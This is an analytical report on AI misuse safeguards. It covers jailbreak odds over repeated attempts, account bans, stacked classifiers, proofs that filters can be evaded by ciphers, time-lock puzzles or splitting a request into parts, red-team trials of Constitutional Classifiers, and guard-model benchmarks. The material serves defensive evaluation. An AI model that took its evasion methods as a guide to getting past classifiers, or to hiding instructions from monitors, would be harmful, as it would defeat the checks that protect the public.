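If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% after 10 attempts, 50% after 139 and 92% after 500. A safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts will therefore probably fail against anyone who can make several hundred of them.

An account ban limits the number of attempts, k. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (p) and the provider closes the account after ten failures, a user who cannot open another account has about a 5% chance of succeeding. Without a ban, the provider would need a classifier that cut p fifty-fold, to about 0.01%, to keep the chance that low over 500 attempts.

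A user can undo this gain by opening new accounts. With 14 accounts of ten attempts each, the chance of success is back to 50%, and with 50 accounts it is 92%. The University of Cambridge runs an index of what it costs to verify fake accounts on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms, and Min (2025) reports prices as low as 8 cents. Fifty verifications at that price would cost $4. An AI provider can make an account more expensive by also asking for payment details or proof of identity, so these prices are only a rough guide.

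Well-organised groups have replaced banned accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resold access to Anthropic's models to companies copying the models' abilities. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place, and a single network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. At ten attempts each, that many accounts would allow 200,000 attempts. However, these companies wanted many ordinary answers, and a lone misuser is unlikely to have similar resources.

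The value of a ban can be expressed more generally as the time it adds for an attacker. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring this with two red teams. One team attacks the safeguards without losing its accounts, but the developer adds time to its score whenever it would have been banned. The other team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, which determines how much time to add.

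If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the first success takes 200 attempts on average, or about 17 hours at five minutes per attempt. If the provider bans an account after every ten failures, the user would need 19 or 20 replacement accounts on average. If each replacement takes a minute to create, the bans add about 20 minutes, which is hardly a deterrent. If identity checks make it take a day, the bans add nearly three weeks.

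All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Repeating an approach that has already failed may be useless, so 500 similar attempts can be much less likely to succeed than the formula implies. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed than it implies. In one trial by Cunningham and colleagues, red teamers found a single high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The next person to use such a vulnerability would not need to repeat that search. A ban is therefore useful against people who are still searching for a bypass, but it does little against someone who already has one.

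### Tasks with many steps and systems with several safeguards

Some kinds of misuse require many successful answers. If a project has ten steps and the user has an independent 60% chance of getting a usable answer at each one, the chance of completing all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A classifier that often fails on single questions could therefore still be effective against a long project.

However, the user may be able to retry each step. Three independent attempts raise the chance of success on one step to 93.6% and the chance of completing all ten to about 52%. Retrying works only if the user can tell when an answer has failed. A block is obvious, but a wrong answer may not be, and Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts usually cannot check scientific claims themselves.

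A single bypass that works on every step removes the gain. Suppose that 60% of misusers have such a bypass and the rest have none. The average success rate on any one question is still 60%, but now 60% of misusers complete the project instead of 0.6%. A provider therefore cannot distinguish the two situations from the average rate alone, which is why Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks rather than on occasional harmful answers. But even a universal jailbreak may leave the user with worse answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two bypasses on difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

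The same reasoning applies to stacked safeguards. Suppose the service adds a second classifier that also misses 5% of harmful exchanges, and blocks whatever either classifier flags. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same exchange 0.25% of the time, or about one harmful exchange every four days. If they always failed together, the second classifier would add nothing and five would still get through each day. The pairs of language-model judges that Yang tested were worth about 1.3 independent layers. If the two classifiers were also worth 1.3 layers, they would miss about 2% of harmful exchanges (0.05^1.3), or about two a day.

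Error rates also depend on how the classifiers are combined. If either of two classifiers can block an exchange, wrongful blocks can nearly double, from 5,000 to almost 10,000 a day. Requiring both to agree reduces wrongful blocks but increases misses, since one mistaken pass is enough to let an exchange through. The later system of Cunningham and colleagues is closer to the second arrangement. A linear probe reads all the traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores. In the running example, the probe would escalate about 550,000 exchanges a day, and the system would block 5,000 of them. The second stage spares many legitimate users a block, but it cannot catch anything that the probe fails to escalate.

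### A written policy in the same terms

A written policy has no recall, but it can enter the calculation as s, the share of harmful exchanges that never happen because people comply with the rule or fear the sanction. If N harmful exchanges a day would occur without the policy, and the classifier has recall r, the number that succeed is:

N × (1 − s) × (1 − r)

Suppose N is 100 harmful exchanges and the policy prevents 30% of them. The policy alone would let 70 through, the classifier alone 5, and the two together 3.5. To match the classifier, the policy would have to prevent 95% of harmful exchanges. Preventing 30% would also lower the base rate and so make the classifier's flags slightly less reliable, with precision at the lower false positive rate falling from about 1.9% to 1.3%.

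The multiplication again assumes independence, which is doubtful because the people who obey a rule are probably also the easiest for the classifier to stop. Suppose that casual users account for 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges and determined misusers for 20, and that the classifier misses one exchange from the casual users and four from the determined ones. A policy that deters half of the casual users and none of the determined ones would reduce attempts by 40%, but successes would fall by only 10%, from 5 to 4.5 a day.

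Sanctions may work better against determined misusers, because they raise the cost of continuing. Clymer and colleagues build this into a model of expected yearly harm:

harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of succeeding after spending time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success. For example, suppose a project takes ten weeks with an unrestricted model and anyone who persists succeeds. If 20% of would-be misusers would spend ten weeks on it but only 8% would spend fifteen, safeguards that add five weeks would cut successes by 60%.

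The distribution f(t) comes from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also fix the number of attempts, so the effect of a written rule that dissuades someone from starting would have to be represented as a reduction in a. Since the model treats attempts as independent, they simulate a shared universal jailbreak separately. With their example settings, risk passed the acceptable level three months after the jailbreak appeared. This would give a developer time to respond to a slow project, but not to one that takes a few days.

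A provider can count flags and bans, and can estimate recall by testing the classifier, but it cannot work out from these figures how much misuse the policy prevents. If the classifier catches 57 harmful exchanges a day at 95% recall, the provider can infer about 60 attempts, but the policy might have prevented another 40 or none. Estimating the policy's effect requires a comparison. For instance, the provider could remind a random half of new users of the rules and then count the flags in each half. This would measure the effect of the reminder rather than of the policy itself, which applies to both halves.

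### What mathematics says about filters

The examples so far have assumed that developers can keep reducing a classifier's error rates. Two groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that some errors are unavoidable. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine "semantic censorship", which filters by what a text means or what a program does, as opposed to syntactic censorship, which checks for fixed words or patterns.

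One argument that filtering has limits is based on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computers can decide. If some programs have a behavioural property, such as acting as malware, and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property. A filter therefore cannot sort all programs perfectly into permitted and forbidden ones.

The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory and to filters that must answer correctly in every case. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly hold for real systems, where memory and text length are limited, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem remains hard. The theorem does not rule out a filter that refuses every program it cannot analyse, though such a filter would block some harmless ones. It also gives no estimate of how often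 a filter would be wrong about the programs people actually request.

Their second theorem does cover texts of limited length. It has three conditions:

- The model can carry out any reversible transformation of its answer that the user specifies, such as putting it into code.
- A coded version of a forbidden text also counts as forbidden if the recipient can decode it.
- The filter receives only the answer and does not know which codes the user can read.

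Under these conditions, the filter must permit every answer or none. Suppose it permits a weather report and forbids a recipe for poison. Some cipher turns the recipe into exactly that weather report. Since the user might know the cipher, the filter would have to forbid the weather report too, and the same argument applies to any other permitted text.

This proof requires the filter to exclude every possibility, however unlikely, but a practical classifier only has to make mistakes rarely enough. The third condition also fails when a classifier reads the request along with the answer, because a user who explains a code to the model also explains it to the classifier. Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result would not apply to such methods, and that they did not consider methods that use the model's internal states.

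Some evidence suggests that the extra information helps. Cunningham and colleagues compared separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that read each answer in context. Red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the single one, which is less than half the rate. The size of the difference is uncertain because they found only two vulnerabilities in the single classifier.

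Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their results on computing power instead. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the version they use, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, chooses a number r, and asks for:

r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone who does not know the two primes is believed to need t squarings, one after another, and extra computers do not speed this up. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is large enough, a model that can run for a minute could solve the puzzle, while a filter limited to one second could not.

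In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that only the solution to a puzzle can decrypt it. The encrypted instruction looks like random digits, which the attacker uses to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. A specially constructed model can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also requires a great many possible harmless prompts, because the instruction is hidden in the choice among them.

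The theorem's most restrictive condition concerns the model, because it proves only that there is some model for which no fast filter works. Ball and colleagues build theirs to look for hidden instructions, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The result therefore rules out a fast external filter that is guaranteed to work on every model, but leaves open whether a provider can filter prompts well for the particular model it sells. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived flaws in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. That case is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it is weak evidence of how likely a similar flaw is in a chatbot.

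The theorem would still apply if suspicious prompts were sent to a slower and more powerful filter, because a fast first stage would not flag the attack prompts as suspicious. It might not apply to a linear probe, which reads the model's activations, because it covers only filters outside the model. Ball and colleagues can extend the result to much more powerful filters if the model and the attacker share a secret key. A shared key is a concern mainly when someone has sabotaged the model or the model is acting deceptively, and less so when an ordinary customer misuses it.

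For filters that check answers, Ball and colleagues' theorem is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the proof constructs both the model and the definition of harm, and an answer counts as harmful only if it contains a particular hidden puzzle. Ball and colleagues are concerned with cases where harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients, and they accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are probably closer to the easy case, because a novice has to be able to read and follow them.

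A user who can assemble a harmful whole from harmless parts needs neither the puzzles nor the codes. Glukhov and colleagues use ransomware as an example, since each of its functions may be ordinary software by itself (backup programs also encrypt files). If the user requests the parts in separate conversations, a filter that judges one conversation at a time never receives the whole. This argument also applies to syntactic filters, and it holds even if the filter judges every text correctly.

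Splitting a request into parts requires the user to know which parts to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the method pointless, as when a user asks for single letters but must already know the text to put them in order. The method is therefore more worrying when used by a skilled programmer who wants to save time than by a novice who needs the plan itself.

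The method can also take many requests. In the extreme case Glukhov and colleagues describe, a filter permits only two different answers, and the user extracts a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 exchanges. A filter that examines each exchange separately would find nothing wrong, but a provider that monitors accounts could notice the pattern. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem and adding measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

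## Red-team trials and benchmarks of classifiers

The impossibility proofs do not show how often a real classifier fails when people try to defeat it. Developers measure this mainly by paying people to try. The most detailed published trials tested Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping users make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

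### How a constitution becomes a classifier

Sharma and colleagues begin with a classifier constitution, which describes forbidden and permitted content. In their published example on chemical weapons, the forbidden part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as getting around export controls. The much longer permitted part includes baking, soap-making, school laboratory procedures and wastewater treatment. It also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as forged identity cards and ransomware, so that the classifier learns to ignore these requests, which other safeguards have to handle.

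A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. To vary these examples, the developers translate and paraphrase them and rewrite some as known kinds of jailbreak. They also add ordinary harmless exchanges collected from contractors rather than users. If a new danger emerges, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

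In one comparison, adding training examples from the part of the constitution that covers permitted content improved jailbreak detection by over 40%. A classifier that cannot tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, so it misses more misuse.

The developers use the examples to fine-tune two language models. One, the request classifier, reads the user's input inside a template that describes the task and predicts whether the next words should label that input harmful. It also learns to block any request that tries to set up a code, whatever the coded content. This partly addresses the weakness that Glukhov and colleagues used in their proof about ciphers.

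The answer classifier has a harder job because it works while the main model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if this estimate passes the threshold. The opening of a harmful answer may be perfectly innocent, so the developers change what they train the classifier to get right as training proceeds:

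p(t) = (1 − w) × s(t) + w × max(s(1), …, s(t))

Here s(t) is the classifier's score at token t, and p(t) is the prediction that training compares with the correct label for the whole answer. The weight w starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. At first, each token's score counts by itself, which keeps learning stable, but later only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the service uses the classifier, since a single high score ends the answer.

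Sharma and colleagues used 10,000 complete answers to attempted jailbreaks to test whether classifiers would stop an answer before harmful information appeared. The system blocked 96.7% of the answers. In 117 cases, or about 1.2%, the answer classifier intervened too late, according to a language model that graded the truncated answers.

The developers tried many combinations of the two thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful blocks. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the system could refuse at most 5% of single requests, and at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer conversations than the unguarded model did. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it could refuse at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model.

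### The trial of the prototype

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part, sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Participants were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and tried to find one strategy that would make the guarded model answer all of them. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

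Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Their claim of "over 3,000" hours is near the bottom of that range. They calibrated the estimate against participants' self-reported hours, so it may still be too high.

A language model graded the answers against a list of key points from an unrestricted model's answers to the same question. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unrestricted model's average score. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same level of detail as the unrestricted model, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Success varied widely by question, from only four reports for the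 hardest to more than 30 for the easiest.

These scores could be wrong in either direction. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Participants also had a description of the system and feedback on their first submission, which would help an ordinary attacker. However, they earned full payment for a question once an answer reached half the unrestricted level of detail, so they had no financial reason to seek a better one. A person who lacks only one piece of information might also need far fewer than ten answers.

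The biggest limitation is the false positive rate of the prototype, which no provider could sell because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refused every request would have got a perfect result in the same trial. The trial therefore shows that a classifier can withstand thousands of hours of attack if its developer accepts very many wrongful blocks, but it does not show whether a usable classifier can do the same.

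One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Tests of the classifier alone would have missed this fault. Cunningham and colleagues report that software bugs also created effective jailbreaks during their later work, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

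To find out how much each safeguard contributed, Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the trial's prompts and ran them on four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | about 16% |
| Model with trained refusals | about 14% |
| The same model with the request classifier | 2% |
| The same model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unrestricted model gave a successful answer only 16% of the time, probably because participants had reworded the questions heavily to get past the safeguards. The comparison suggests that the classifiers provided most of the protection, but it may overstate how well trained refusals work. Participants had written these prompts to defeat the complete system, and people who faced only a model's refusals would have chosen easier methods. In the later automated test, different attacks succeeded much more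 often against a model with refusals but no classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues also use the best participant's results to estimate how much the safeguards would hinder a long project. They assume that at each step a user has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer, which leads to success 95% of the time, and a 40% chance of getting a partial one, which leads to success 50% of the time. The user then has a 77% chance of completing each step, compared with 95% with an unrestricted model. For a project of 50 steps, they report that this reduces the chance of success by about five orders of magnitude. For ten steps, the same assumptions give only about an eightfold reduction. Because the calculation also treats the steps as independent, they present it only as an illustration.

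### The version meant for real use

Sharma and colleagues then built a version with far fewer wrongful blocks. It covered only chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and had a much longer list of permitted subjects. They tested it with automated attacks rather than another bounty programme, so the trial of over 3,000 hours is not direct evidence of how well this version works.

The test set contained 5,681 attempted jailbreaks that used methods absent from the classifiers' training examples. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. The initial rate was high partly because the team had discarded attacks that failed against an unrestricted model. No single method got answers to all ten questions. But the developers wrote the attacks in advance, whereas a person could have studied the blocks and adapted, as the automated attacker in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study did.

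On average, the classifiers had little effect on ordinary users. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Running the classifiers raised the cost of computing answers by 23.7%.

People who asked about chemistry fared worse than average. In 1,000 WildChat conversations on the subject, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Among harmless exam questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the easier ones from MMLU, a general test, and 26.05% of the graduate-level ones from GPQA. This supports the earlier assumption that wrongful flags cluster on specialists. When Sharma and colleagues trained larger classifiers and held their ability to stop jailbreaks constant, the false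 positive rate on such questions generally fell, so part of the problem is small classifiers' limited capability in advanced chemistry.

### The 2026 successor

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The first used separate classifiers for requests and answers, like those of Sharma and colleagues. The second used a single classifier for the whole exchange. The third saved computing power by working in two stages, with a small classifier reading everything and passing about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The fourth used a linear probe for the first stage.

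Red teamers tried to get a model to answer eight questions and could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) |
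|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage design | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The most certain improvement is that the final design's classifiers need less than a twentieth of the computing power of the separate classifiers, mainly because linear probes require so little computation. For a typical open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

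The evidence of better protection is weaker, because the lowest rate in the table comes from a single vulnerability. If the final design were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have been expected to produce between three and four vulnerabilities, but red teamers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement over the two-stage design could easily be luck, because at that design's rate they would have found one or none nearly half the time.

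The conditions also changed between campaigns. Anthropic used the designs to guard different models, and for the last two designs it replaced four of the eight questions. It also raised the top reward and paid less for attacks that got fewer questions answered. An attack that got six answered still counted as a high-risk vulnerability, but red teamers now had less reason to report it. The lower rates for the last two designs may partly reflect this weaker incentive.

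The final design also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. Its 0.05% refusal rate is much lower than the 0.38 percentage points in the earlier paper, but the redesign cannot explain most of that difference, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate classifiers refused only 0.073%. Different training data, thresholds or traffic may explain the rest. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic without blocking it. It measures how often the system flagged an exchange, not how often real users are wrongly blocked.

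Red teamers found four attacks on the separate classifiers that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer. By their own account, these attacks took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours, though they did discover one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

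For the two-stage design, the paper reports only that no single attack in the bounty programme answered every question in as much detail as an unrestricted model, which is a weaker claim. A footnote adds that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The table omits these jailbreaks because it counts only results from the bounty programme. A provider's report of no universal jailbreak therefore partly reflects the skill of the people it recruited. The paper does not report a similar outside attack on the final design, but a count of zero after 1,736 hours cannot rule one out.

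One further result bears on whether safeguards fail together. Cunningham and colleagues ran classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming and compared their scores. The probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other, and combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that a different kind of safeguard adds more than a second model of the same kind. In the final design, the combined score for exchanges that reach the second stage is:

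final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may benefit from the second stage more than other users do.

### Tests by government and independent researchers

Anthropic designed both bounty programmes, chose the questions and wrote the payment rules. Outside testers have less reason to favour one company's product, and they can compare several. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 leading AI systems by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It draws on two years of work, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, and the jailbroken answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

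Safeguards did, however, make some attacks much slower. In two systems released six months apart, an expert red teamer took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. Seven hours is a small obstacle for a determined expert but could be a serious one for a novice, and it gives the provider more time to notice the attempts and close the account.

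The institute attributes such gains to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, as well as better refusal training and faster repair of known weaknesses. It tested whole systems, so its figures do not show how much the classifiers alone contributed. It also found almost no relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to attack in a public competition (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about 10% of the variation). More capable models are therefore not automatically safer from misuse, and developers have to invest in safeguards separately.

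Protection is also uneven within a single system. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, says a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours on one model. The Trends Report found that other kinds of misuse usually needed much less effort, partly because developers often build extra classifiers for only one subject. The Anthropic trials have the same restriction, so a low vulnerability rate for weapons questions is very little evidence of protection against fraud or harassment, which those classifiers do not cover.

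On 17 February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, which had earlier withstood over 3,700 hours of human red teaming with only one fully successful attack. That red teaming must have been a different exercise from the one with 113 reports, in which nobody fully succeeded. The method also worked against an input classifier from OpenAI. Hours of human effort are therefore an unreliable measure of a classifier's strength, since software may later do the same work faster. The announcement refers to Constitutional Classifiers in general, so it does not show that Anthropic's final 2026 design failed.

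In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI measured the strength of safeguards by estimating how much an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under the same conditions. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the subjects tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

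The comparison is useful because each model faced the same attacks, but the dollar figures apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks and warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's test. Like the institute's work, these results concern all of a model's safeguards together. A model that was cheap to jailbreak may have had no classifier for that subject, so its failure does not show that a classifier performed badly.

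### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Many companies that build on an open model cannot use Anthropic's classifiers and instead download a public guard model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of these on 1,445 English prompts. Most came from public collections, and Young wrote 145 new ones. Four of the ten illustrate the range of results:

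| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts not passed as safe | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 34.3% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 57 percentage points on the new prompts, possibly because its training data included prompts from the public collections and it had partly memorized the right answers. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove this and that the new prompts may just have been a different, harder kind.

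Young recommends judging guard models by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that measure. But 135 of the 145 new prompts were supposed to be blocked, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 93%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also failed to pass about a third of the harmless prompts, and with only ten harmless prompts in the new set, such errors barely lower a model's score. A company that followed the recommendation might get a filter that annoys its customers and still misses half of the harmful requests.

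Other features of the study make its exact figures unreliable. One example it gives of a new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), which a security manager could ask in good faith. The sources add up to 610 harmless prompts, but the stated total is 510. Young also states in one place that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and in another that it let only 12.5% through. Responses that fitted neither category may explain the gap. In 11.1% and 13.6% of responses, two of the guard models answered a harmful prompt like an ordinary chatbot instead of classifying it. For most of the models, though, the losses on new prompts are so large that errors of this size probably do not explain them.

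*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even more extreme drop. A public detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 previously unseen prompts, which means it correctly flagged none of the harmful ones. The detector may have been trained for a somewhat different task, such as spotting attempts to override a model's instructions, in which case plain harmful requests would not be a fair test. Even then, the perfect score would have badly misled a buyer who relied on it.

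Text may also be unfamiliar because it is in another language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating harmful English requests into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Newer results are more mixed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than those in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

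These three sets of results concern models' own refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about separate classifiers. A classifier could do worse, because providers often choose a small one to save money, and it may understand fewer languages than the model it guards. Two recent guard models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, cover 17 and 119 languages, according to their developers. But according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the multilingual training data for such models is largely machine-translated from English. A classifier trained on translated examples learns how an English speaker's threat or request would look in Swahili, but Swahili speakers may phrase theirs quite differently.

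## Experiments on whether written rules and warnings change behaviour

Red teamers made nearly 1.7 million recorded attempts to defeat the four classifier designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared. Usage policies have had no comparable testing, and no known randomised test has measured whether they reduce AI misuse. The closest evidence comes from experiments in other online settings, where researchers showed a rule or warning to some people but not others and compared their behaviour.

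A written rule can change behaviour by informing people who did not know that something was forbidden, by signalling a norm (what other people do and approve of), or by threatening detection and a penalty. An extortionist already knows that extortion is forbidden and is unlikely to care what other users think, so only the threat has much chance of working.

### Rules about using AI

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) comes closest to directly comparing a rule with a built-in obstacle. The researchers paid crowd workers, who do small online tasks, to summarise a scientific abstract. They told some workers not to use a language model, merely asked others to use their own words, and gave the rest neither instruction. They also made it harder for some workers to paste the abstract into a chatbot, for example by showing it as an image.

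With no request and no obstacle, an estimated 27.6% of workers used a language model. The image alone reduced this to 21.5%, and an obstacle to copying and pasting reduced it to 24.1%. The direct request and both obstacles had significant effects, but the polite request for the worker's own words did not. A plainly worded prohibition can therefore work even when it is easy to ignore, and a weak technical control can leave most of the forbidden behaviour in place. These rates come from a classifier that detects AI-written text, so they include its errors. Asking the workers would have been no better, since a stricter text check identified 31 users and only 11 of them admitted it.

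Rules can look much more effective when someone is watching. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial that randomly allowed or forbade 211 undergraduates to use AI while they studied unfamiliar material. In the first session, about 70% of those allowed to use it did so, compared with almost none of the others. But proctors were watching the students, so anyone who broke the rule was almost certain to be caught. An AI provider's customers work alone, and most will never meet anyone who enforces the policy.

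Other recent experiments tested notices or lessons meant to help users rather than restrain them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Banners warning them about this changed how they saw the chatbot but not its influence on them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested real-time risk warnings in ChatGPT and Claude. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that brief instruction improved how programming students wrote prompts for learning. None of these studies measured misuse, but they show that researchers can run randomised trials inside or around a chatbot.

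### Terms that few people read

Few people read the terms of service that make a usage policy binding. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about 30 minutes to read. The average time spent on the terms of service was 51 seconds, though they take 16 minutes to read.

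Sovern, a law professor, notes that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class, and quotes a clause in the terms that gave the company each user's first-born child. YFile, the news site of York University in Canada, describes a later study by the same researchers with similar results: 77.6% of participants agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and those who opened the terms of service spent about 81 seconds on them.

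A policy that nobody reads can hardly inform anyone or signal a norm. It still gives the provider grounds to close an account, but the threat of closure deters only users who know about it. People can guess that a policy forbids ransomware without reading it, so unread terms are a bigger problem for less obvious rules, such as a ban on passing off a generated image as a real photograph. Neither study tested whether reading the terms would have changed anyone's behaviour.

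### Rules and warnings at the moment of use

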